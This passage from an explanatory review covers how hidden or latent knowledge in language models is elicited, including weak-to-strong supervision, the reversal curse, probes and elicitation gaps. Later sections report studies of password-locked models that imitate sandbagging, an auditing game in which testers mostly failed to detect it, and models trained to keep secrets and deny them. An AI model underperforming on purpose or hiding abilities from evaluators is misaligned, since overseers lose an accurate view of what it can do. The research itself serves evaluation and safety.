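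Their mathematical model suggests why. It represents the correct rule as one direction in a space with very many dimensions. A randomly initialized student starts almost at right angles to that direction and, for sufficiently hard rules, fails to find it even with correct labels. Pretraining can start the student much closer. Within a certain region around the rule, the pull of the weak labels towards it is at least

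μD² − φD,

where D is the student's distance from the rule, μ measures the strength of the pull that correct labels would exert, and φ limits the bias that the supervisor's mistakes add. The expression is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, for example, the labels are sure to pull the student closer until its distance is 0.2. After that, the supervisor's bias may cancel the pull, so better pretraining can't compensate for a biased supervisor indefinitely.

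*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes a student model that starts with only part of the information it needs. In the paper's simulation, inputs have 1,024 dimensions, and pretraining has already narrowed the relevant direction to a particular 128-dimensional subspace. The student has to learn the direction within that subspace from the weak labels. The number of examples required grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the dimension of the full space. Within 10,000 training steps, suitable neurons in the student reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, where 1 is perfect.

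This proof shows that weak labels can bring out a partly learned feature, but it guarantees the student's accuracy on the supervisor's task only up to the supervisor's own level. The student is more capable overall in this model because it keeps other abilities that its specialized supervisor never had.

### Errors that the student can share

Burns and colleagues warn that copying may be a bigger problem in the future than in their experiments. Nobody had trained their students to imitate small language models, whereas a future model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Fine-tuning it on human labels may therefore teach it to report what the human judge would conclude. In Li and Cai's analysis, such a student can easily express human errors.

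The earlier example of novices and experts shows how this could happen. If the training labels contain the popular wrong answer, that is strong evidence that a novice wrote them. The model can then best predict the remaining labels by answering as a novice, even if it has also learned what experts say.

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor predictor of this risk. Li and Cai describe two cases where the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 if its features can't express the larger of the supervisors' errors, and 6 if they can.

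Supervision can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label images corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. Human judges would face the same difficulty if a model's work went beyond the cases they knew.

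Jeon and colleagues propose using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. The student first trains on examples where all supervisors agree, then adjusts the weights as it learns. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without being told which one that was. The method beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data.

Agreement, however, can't expose a mistake that all the supervisors make. If five supervisors each overestimate a number by 3, they agree perfectly. Li and Cai show that even unlimited unlabeled data may not reveal whether weak supervision has helped. They construct two possible worlds in which the inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are identical, and only the correct answers differ. A researcher without correct labels couldn't tell the two apart, yet the student's squared error is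 3 lower than the supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other.

A few correct labels can be enough to choose among supervisors. In this linear setting, choosing among m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. Several practical methods take their correct labels from a related task. Lang and colleagues use other datasets to train the student to predict whether it knows an answer. Where it probably does, they train it on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. This did better than the confidence loss in all six comparisons, though the student supervised by GPT-2 recovered only 15% of the gap on BoolQ.

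Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead train a small network to recognize from the supervisor's activations when the supervisor is right. In their multiple-choice experiments, they trained this filter on one set of questions with known answers and applied it to others. About 98% of the labels it accepted from Qwen3-0.6B were correct, although that model averaged only 52.6% on the tests. Students trained on the accepted labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones. This is encouraging, but the students were learning almost entirely from correct answers to questions that a weak model could handle. The filter also worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

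The same researchers trained Qwen3-8B on math answers from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 4% of the competition problems in the test. Qwen3-8B scored 18.9% before training, 26.0% after training on unfiltered answers, 26.6% after training on filtered ones and 27.4% after training on correct ones, so most of the gain did not depend on the filter. Shao and colleagues had obtained large gains from random rewards with an earlier Qwen model, so some of this improvement may also have needed little information from the supervisor.

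### Methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to use weak labels. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the reward modeling that had given Burns and colleagues their worst results. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and their best method reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

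The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data, and 0.97 is probably too high. Tests on new tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging math solutions and 0.47 on code, about double the score of the human-tuned methods on code. Another of the agents' methods reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on code, where the student's answers before training were much less accurate. The researchers disqualified some other high scores on math and code, which came from neither weak supervision nor latent ability in the student.

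Several of the successful methods get most of their information from the student. One, with a PGR of 0.93, starts with a CCS probe. The probe can't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the method chooses the end that agrees with more of the supervisor's labels. Given enough examples, this can work even if the supervisor is right only slightly more than half the time. The method then gives more weight to labels on which the supervisor and the probe agree, and trains the student to stay consistent when the two replies are swapped.

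Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the student's own preference as a starting estimate and the supervisor's label as evidence. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, while a supervisor that is right 60% of the time chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73,

so the method overrules the supervisor. The full version estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, trains the student on the resulting probabilities, and repeats the process with the improved student.

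Wen and colleagues tried this second method on Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences for helpful replies and Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student had given reply A only a 55% chance, the result would have been 45%, and the method would have kept the supervisor's label.

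The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the base model's preferences and that the method has no fundamental limitation. They asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token, without letting it reason first. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and the base model may instead have had no clear basis for preferring one reply to the other. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tried on a production model.

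### A ceiling that people can check

PGR is measured against a ceiling, which in these experiments is the strong model's performance after fine-tuning on correct labels. This ceiling only shows how well the model does after one kind of training, though Burns and colleagues think of it as roughly everything the model knows about the task. In one of eight multiple-choice comparisons by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the student trained on filtered weak labels did significantly better than the one trained on correct labels, so the ceiling in that case was not the limit of what the model could do.

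When answers are scored against human judgments, a student can lose points for an ability that people lack. If the judges are wrong in 10% of cases, a student that is always right scores 90%, while one that predicts the judges perfectly scores 100%. A PGR near 1 on chat preferences therefore shows that a weak model's labels can bring out the ability to predict what people prefer, but not that the student has better judgment than people do.

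Burns and colleagues also worry that their base models probably saw many of the answers, or something close to them, in human text during pretraining. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out. As a partial test, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from images without any labels. The student clearly outperformed AlexNet, so it didn't need to have seen the labels in pretraining. But people can recognize objects in photographs, so the experiment doesn't test an ability that humans lack.

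The chess puzzles come closer, because the best move does not depend on anyone's opinion, though strong players can solve many of them too. The PGR on these puzzles was near zero with the weakest supervisors, but it isn't clear how much of that was due to chess and how much to the size of the gap between supervisor and student.

A better test would take a task that people do badly and set the ceiling with facts recorded independently of any judge, such as the bloggers' own profiles in the author-gender test. The student would learn only from those people's labels. A high PGR would then be direct evidence that supervisors can bring out an ability they lack. The high scores so far are evidence only that flawed labels can direct a model to a distinction it already draws readily, on tasks where someone could check the result. Where nobody can check it, a researcher would face the problem Li and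 Cai describe, in which the student's answers look the same whether the labels have helped or done harm.

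## What does a model use in prediction but fail to give when asked?

Fine-tuning on correct labels sometimes brings out almost nothing of what a model knows about a task, although the weak-supervision experiments used it to bring out roughly everything. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models until they could complete the biographies of 100,000 people almost perfectly, then fine-tuned them on correct answers to questions about half of those people. The models still couldn't answer the same questions about the other half.

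### Facts filed under the wrong key

Each fictional person had a unique name and six attributes, which the biography gave in a fixed order: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. The main model had 124 million parameters and trained only on these biographies. After 540 passes through them, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time.

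Fine-tuning used six questions about each of 50,000 people, such as which company the person had worked for. On questions about the other 50,000 people, the model's average accuracy was 9.7%. More than half of that came from dates of birth, which it got right 33% of the time. Using a model over five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, did not improve the result, and neither did changing the fine-tuning settings. Changing the biographies made much more difference.

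| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the usual order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in the usual order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li fitted probes to a model's activations at several points in a biography to find out where it stored each fact. When the model was trained on one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always correct before any of the attributes appeared. Probes given only a person's name produced similar results, and their accuracy closely matched how well the fine-tuned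 model answered questions.

Training probably stored the facts this way because the network could predict the employer without using the name. There were 67,200 possible dates of birth and 200 birthplaces, or about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and birthplace, which come before the employer in each biography, identify nearly everyone. A question that contains only the name leaves out the details the network uses to predict the employer. If the order varies, the employer sometimes comes straight after the name, and the network has to predict it from the name alone. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the higher accuracy for dates of birth to the date always coming straight after the name.

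So the model uses the fact in prediction but doesn't give it when asked. A user should still be able to get the employer by giving the name and letting the model recite the biography, because the model predicts every step of that recitation well. The accuracies in the table are for direct answers, so they don't test this.

Changes to pretraining also helped. When the researchers mixed the questions about half the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography each. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. This raised accuracy on the people with a single biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, although those people's biographies stayed the same and fine-tuning included no questions about them. Adding ordinary books and encyclopedia articles instead didn't have this effect. Whether a model can answer a question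 about a fact therefore depends partly on how it has learned to store similar facts.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and again treats varied wording as crucial for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorize text. Well-known facts appear in many wordings in real pretraining data, so the problem should mostly affect obscure ones.

### One direction at a time

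Varied wording doesn't help if every version presents a fact in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each that put the description before the name. The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who fit a description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when asked who a named person was. Larger models, more data, and extra facts stated in both orders made no difference.

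The reversed facts did not show up in the output probabilities either. When training had put the name before the description, a model later shown the description gave the right name no more probability than a random one. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt. The models could therefore make the inference but had not stored its result, so they lacked the knowledge in the form needed to answer the question.

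Next-token prediction explains this fairly well. A sentence that ends with Hawthorne's name trains the model to predict the name from the work, but not the work from the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid inverse. For example, knowing that Hawthorne is a composer doesn't tell anyone which composer a question means. Berglund and colleagues largely avoided this problem by writing each description to fit only one person.

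They also tested models on real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents from those correct pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Llama base models were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity, although they had none of the later training that may have taught GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals.

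In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare. As a remedy, they train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary next-token training still gave near 0% accuracy on reversed facts, even though the model had seen many other facts in both orders. They also trained the model to write out full sentences after seeing them with some words blanked out. This raised accuracy to 45% on fictional celebrities and 17% on comparisons between made-up creatures. Accuracy fell back to zero if the blanks never covered the word that the reversed question asked for.

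Even after successful training, the activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A linear classifier couldn't tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the model stores two separate entries, though they can't rule out a nonlinear connection between the entries. If they are right, the remedy teaches the model the reversed fact rather than eliciting it from the original.

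### Completing a fact and recalling it

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested current models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model, given the article up to where the fact appears, could usually supply it by completing the sentence or answering a question. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning first.

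Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would count as knowing only 72% of the facts.

Comparing popular and obscure articles avoids this problem because the same definitions apply to both. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed articles and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. The biography experiments predict this pattern if obscure facts appear in fewer forms, although page views are only a rough measure of how many forms a fact appears in.

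The reversal problem had shrunk on these facts but hadn't disappeared. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the originals for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice results are compatible with a model storing each direction of a fact separately. Suppose a model has stored only that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. It may be unable to name the band when asked which one played its first show there. But if the question lists Oasis among four bands, the model can recall where each band first played, using the fact in its original direction. Success on such a question does show that the model has another way to reach the answer when it is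 given the candidates.

### Answers that never come up

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much more a model can recognize than produce. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it hadn't come up, and compared several ways of scoring the candidates. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

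In one question, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a 76% probability and "Volvo" about 1%, and its output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. When the researchers showed Gemma each candidate and measured the probability that it would judge the candidate "True", those probabilities ranked five pairs correctly, while a probe on its activations ranked all eight correctly.

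On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the count also left out questions where the model had produced the answer in other words. If an answer never appears in 1,000 attempts, its probability is very likely below 0.3%, so drawing more samples is a poor way to find it.

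The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions. Its examples of correct answers were those to which the model had assigned the highest probability, so a probe that had only learned to recognize likely answers would have ranked the unsampled correct answers low. But those answers were added from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model, so the probe could have identified some of the added answers by differences in wording.

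Picking the candidate with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%. A user who doesn't know the answer can't add it to the list, so the method can't extract most of this knowledge, even though the model can evaluate the answer once it is listed.

### Reaching a fact through other facts

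Reasoning before answering can bring out facts that a model fails to give when asked directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models simple factual questions with reasoning switched on or off and allowed up to 100 attempts. The advantage of reasoning persisted as the number of attempts grew, whereas in the math experiments base models caught up with trained ones. In one case, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once. The questions mostly required a single fact, so breaking them into steps can't explain much of the gain.

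Some of the benefit of reasoning came from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised first-attempt accuracy on a set of hard questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, while using the phrase once helped less. No amount of filler was as good as real reasoning, and beyond about 2,000 tokens it started to hurt performance.

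The content of the reasoning explains most of the rest. The researchers extracted the related facts that the model had mentioned and removed any that gave away the answer. Adding this short list to the prompt and asking the question again with reasoning off recovered most of the benefit. Related facts seem to lead the model to the answer, much as a date and place of birth led to the employer in the biographies. However, reasoning that contained false facts was more likely to end in a false answer.

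Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5–20% of those they hadn't encoded, so most of the effect depends on what the model has stored. Reasoning also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. A model that reasons can name several candidates and check each in the original direction, so it can answer without having stored the fact in reverse.

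Models don't necessarily use this kind of reasoning as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a simple cue improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions, but didn't help with math. It also reports that reinforcement learning can train models to retrieve stored facts better.

### Reading the probabilities instead of the answer

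Sometimes a model reaches the right judgment but loses it at the last step. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical arguments, half of which contained a small change that made the conclusion invalid. The model answered "yes" every time it was asked whether the conclusion followed, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

The probabilities were much more informative. Before a network computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score called a logit. The model answers "yes" whenever the margin

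m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

is above zero. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was above zero for all of them. On average it was 4.6 standard deviations too high. Moving the cutoff, using a value fitted to arguments with other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81.0% without any change to the model.

Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.9%, and the average margin moved to almost exactly zero, while the ranking of the arguments changed little. The examples mainly corrected the model's bias towards "yes". This may help explain why solved examples with random labels can improve a base model's answers, since they too show that both answers occur.

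A probe on the network's activations reached an AUROC of 0.964, so it found more than the margin did. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the difference was much smaller, at 0.989 against 0.980. Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to separate three cases:

- If the margin ranks the answers well but the output is wrong, a new cutoff or a better prompt should correct it.
- If a probe succeeds and the margin is no better than chance, the information is inside the network but doesn't reach the output.
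- If both are near chance, there is no sign that the model has worked out the answer.

The last case appeared when models had to say where an ant would end up after a long series of moves on a grid. The margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. On short routes the scores were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer but only some of that part reached the output.

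A badly placed cutoff can't explain the hidden facts in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how the candidate answers to one question rank against each other. Adding the same amount to every score leaves that ranking unchanged. A different prompt could still change the ranking, so the result doesn't prove that no question could bring out the knowledge.

Asking a model to state its own estimate can be less reliable than reading its probabilities. In early tests for *Inside-Out*, models did poorly when asked to write a probability or a score, while the probability they gave to the word "True" worked substantially better. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in models that fill in missing values of an unknown function. In some trials, the values they filled in rose in nearly a straight line, but the models called the function's shape unclear or even decreasing when asked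 about it. The paper presents these trials as representative, but they don't show how often this happens.

When a model describes a pattern, it has to predict words about the pattern instead of the next value in it. These are separate predictions, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. The same difficulty arises in general when we ask a model to state something it works out in order to make a prediction. However, these examples come from a few narrow tasks and don't show that models are always poor at describing their own estimates.

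### What a probe can prove

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between probes and models' verbal answers. The study tested whether four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could identify three things about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in an external system. Probes got all three right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 requests. The models' own answers got all three right only 54–69% of the time when the prompt explained the labels and gave four examples.

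But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompts contained four labelled requests. Simple classifiers trained on the same 1,600, using only the text of the requests, were right 83–86% of the time, more often than any model's verbal answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe beat the verbal answers by 26 percentage points, and the best of these classifiers beat them by 18. Much of the gap could therefore come from what the probe learned from the labels about the researchers' categories.

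The activations contained information beyond the obvious wording. On 220 requests written to mislead, such as one that mentions "current stock" but already supplies the number it asks for, the probes scored 58–62% and the text classifiers 36–39%. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might produce better answers. To test whether the models are unable to express this information, researchers could fine-tune them to answer in words, using the same 1,600 labels.

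A probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the network has computed. Villuri and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 warning that probes need controls for this reason. In the logic experiment, they tested each probe on argument structures absent from its training data. Comparing words gave an AUROC of only 0.76, and the probe still reached 0.90 when valid and invalid conclusions used the same words.

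The results for freely written answers were less favorable to probes. Ten simple features of the visible answer predicted whether it was correct at least as well as the probes did. If a probe outperforms the model's own answer but not a classifier that reads the same text, it is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

The researchers assigned employers in the biographies at random, which is a strong control because a probe can't work out one person's employer from a rule it learned on other people. The same kind of probe failed on the model trained with one biography per person, so it is very unlikely that the probe supplied the answers in the successful cases.

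Even a well-controlled probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's predictions, a well-known risk that *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes. Karvonen tested for this in his chess model by altering the information inside the network. Choo and colleagues didn't run this kind of test, so their probes don't show that the models use the information when they choose a tool.

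A failed probe can be equally misleading. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe applied to only a person's name recovered almost nothing about the employer, but the model predicted the employer nearly perfectly after processing the preceding sentences. The weights stored the fact, but the activations encoded it only after the model had processed that text.

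## How can a failed attempt be told from a missing ability?

A negative result, such as the probe that found no trace of an employer in a person's name, can mean either that the ability is missing or that the method is poor. If a method does bring out an ability, the model must have had most of what it needed, unless the success was luck or the method supplied the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on what an AI system can do, but not upper bounds.

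The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance under one method and its performance under the best known method. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly when asked plainly and 55% with the best of ten prompts, a gap of 15 points. An eleventh prompt might widen the gap to 30 points, but no further prompt can narrow it, as long as the 55% holds up on new questions. Every measured gap is therefore a lower bound on the gap that a perfect method would reveal.

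*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test configuration unless the testers report how they elicited those capabilities. It cites work by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which the elicitation method affected performance on certain tasks much more than the model version did.

A tester may also fail to recognize an ability. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves that a model able to draw finer distinctions than its tester, as well as all the tester's own, can answer as though it drew only the tester's, and the tester will see nothing unusual. A model can't appear to draw a distinction it lacks, because it has to answer inputs that look the same to it in the same way, and a tester who can tell them apart will notice. When the model's distinctions are finer than the tester's, trying harder to elicit the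 ability doesn't help, but a more discerning tester may. The proof shows that an ability could go unnoticed but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

To measure how often a method misses an ability, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning them to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a 7-billion-parameter programming model imitated the poor code of a 1-billion-parameter one unless a particular sentence appeared before and after the problem. Most of the training examples with weak answers had other sentences in those places, so that the model would respond only to the right one.

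The researchers then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password. Fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of it on programming, math and explaining bugs in code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a written solution.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed well below their hidden ability, however many examples they trained on. A tester who didn't know about the password could easily mistake this level for the limit of the model's ability.

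Fine-tuning on 512 solutions from one area of math also restored performance in the others, and similar transfer occurred between math and programming. The transfer usually occurred even when each subject had its own password, though results varied across multiple-choice subjects.

When the researchers had no demonstrations, they rewarded correct answers instead. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from that round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and bug explanation. It worked less well in math, because the locked model imitated a weak model that solved few problems, so there were few correct answers to reinforce. Demonstrations did restore the math ability, which shows that the model still had it and that the method fell short because the model's initial answers were poor.

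Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game*. They hid abilities with ordinary password-locking and with a more robust method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability with either lock, while steering did not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning brought out the ability hidden by circuit breaking. Two quite different methods, prompting and steering, can therefore both fail to bring out an ability the model has.

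### Judging a model without the answer key

Restoring a known ability is easier than telling whether an unfamiliar model has a hidden one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organized by the UK AI Security Institute and partners. One team prepared five models and, in two of them, locked part of the model's ability behind a password to imitate sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The other team tried to identify those two using prompts, transcripts and probes, but classified only one of the five models correctly.

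Prompting was particularly misleading because many prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, improved the honest models as much as the locked ones. The testers also suspected that one model had hidden abilities when it was only a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that did nothing. They mistook a missing ability for a hidden one because they had expected the models they were judging to be more capable than the Llama model they used for comparison.

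Fine-tuning on one correct solution to a test problem restored all the hidden performance. But it also raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, and the comparison model gained as much on a reasoning test. These gains are false alarms in a search for deliberate hiding, but they may still show latent ability, because a model can't learn much science from one worked solution. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one game, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win just by repeating the demonstrated moves. The testers also picked the training stage with the best test score for each model, which probably exaggerates all the gains somewhat.

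On a set of hacking exercises, one locked model gained about 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password. So even when researchers plant an ability, they can't assume the model's score with the password is the best it can do.

### Abilities that were never on display

The main objection to these experiments is that the hidden abilities may have been unusually easy to recover. Every locked model could still give the strong answers when the prompt contained the password, so fine-tuning perhaps only had to extend that behavior to other prompts. If an ability has only ever been used for prediction, the model may never have expressed it in an answer, and fine-tuning would have no such behavior to extend.

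Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that hidden abilities may be less salient in real models. Their locks also seem to have been fragile, because fine-tuning on the weak model's own poor answers slightly improved accuracy on two of the four tasks, even though those answers showed none of the hidden ability.

To check whether the results depended on adding the lock late in training, the researchers trained small networks from scratch to apply simple functions to strings of digits, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as much data as unlocking networks that had learned the task first, but still not much. This partly answers the objection, but these networks also learned to write the correct answers whenever the password appeared, so they too had practice at expressing the ability.

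*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examined hidden knowledge that nobody had planted for an experiment. It studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. On subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Qwen3 models often made false claims but occasionally answered correctly, which indicates that they had the knowledge. The researchers tested several methods of eliciting it on 90 questions and judged the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

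No method removed every false answer, but the most reliable ones included adding truthful answers on other topics to the prompt, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, and having the model continue plain text instead of replying as a chat assistant. One version of the plain-text method presented a censored answer from a "Chinese AI" and then had the model write the reply of an "Unbiased AI". This changes which author the model is predicting, as the specialist textbook did in the example of novices and experts.

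These results make it less likely that elicitation works only on artificial locks. They don't show that it works on abilities that no author in the training text displays, because people have written openly about the censored events and the models presumably learned the facts from that writing.

A model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 500 user questions, with answers that always suited a person of one gender but never mentioned gender. The model had to infer the gender to predict the answers. Other examples trained it to deny knowing it.

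The researchers then began the model's reply themselves with openings such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish it. A smaller model that read the result identified the user's gender over 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The approach was about as successful with a model trained to follow coded instructions without revealing them.

Some models were trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Asking them for the word in English was largely ineffective, as fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word. The success rate improved notably when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. If they had tried only English, they would have greatly underestimated how accessible the secret was.

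Reading the models' activations generally helped, but less than having the models complete a prepared reply. A model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using it, so its activations often contain no trace of the secret. In an earlier draft, these methods looked unrealistically effective on the secret-word models because the small training sets had left artificial patterns in the activations. The researchers later mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data to prevent this.

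The gender result is encouraging because the model had never stated the fact during this training and had used it only to predict answers. But it is a single either-or fact that the model already had words for. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with fictional biographies are less encouraging. Fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people brought out almost nothing about the others, whereas the password-locked models could be unlocked with between one and a few hundred examples. Success rates on planted abilities therefore probably overstate how often abilities used only for prediction can be brought out.

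### Gaps in ordinary models

Large elicitation gaps also occur in models that nobody has trained to hide anything. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They measured each by its compute-equivalent gain,

CEG = C′ / C,

where C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation that would produce an equally good model without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique helps as much as five times the training computation would.

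Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5 on at least some tests. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain above 26 on one set of language tasks, and asking for step-by-step reasoning had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Fine-tuning, where a technique required it, typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey included no new experiments, and many of its figures are lower bounds because the published results could show only that an improved model had beaten some larger one. Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in individual estimates.

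Only some of these gains come from latent abilities. Solved examples and step-by-step prompts leave the weights unchanged, but a model that improves by using a calculator or searching the web gets part of its answer from outside. Developers now train many models to reason at length by default, so a step-by-step prompt probably adds less than it did when the survey was written.

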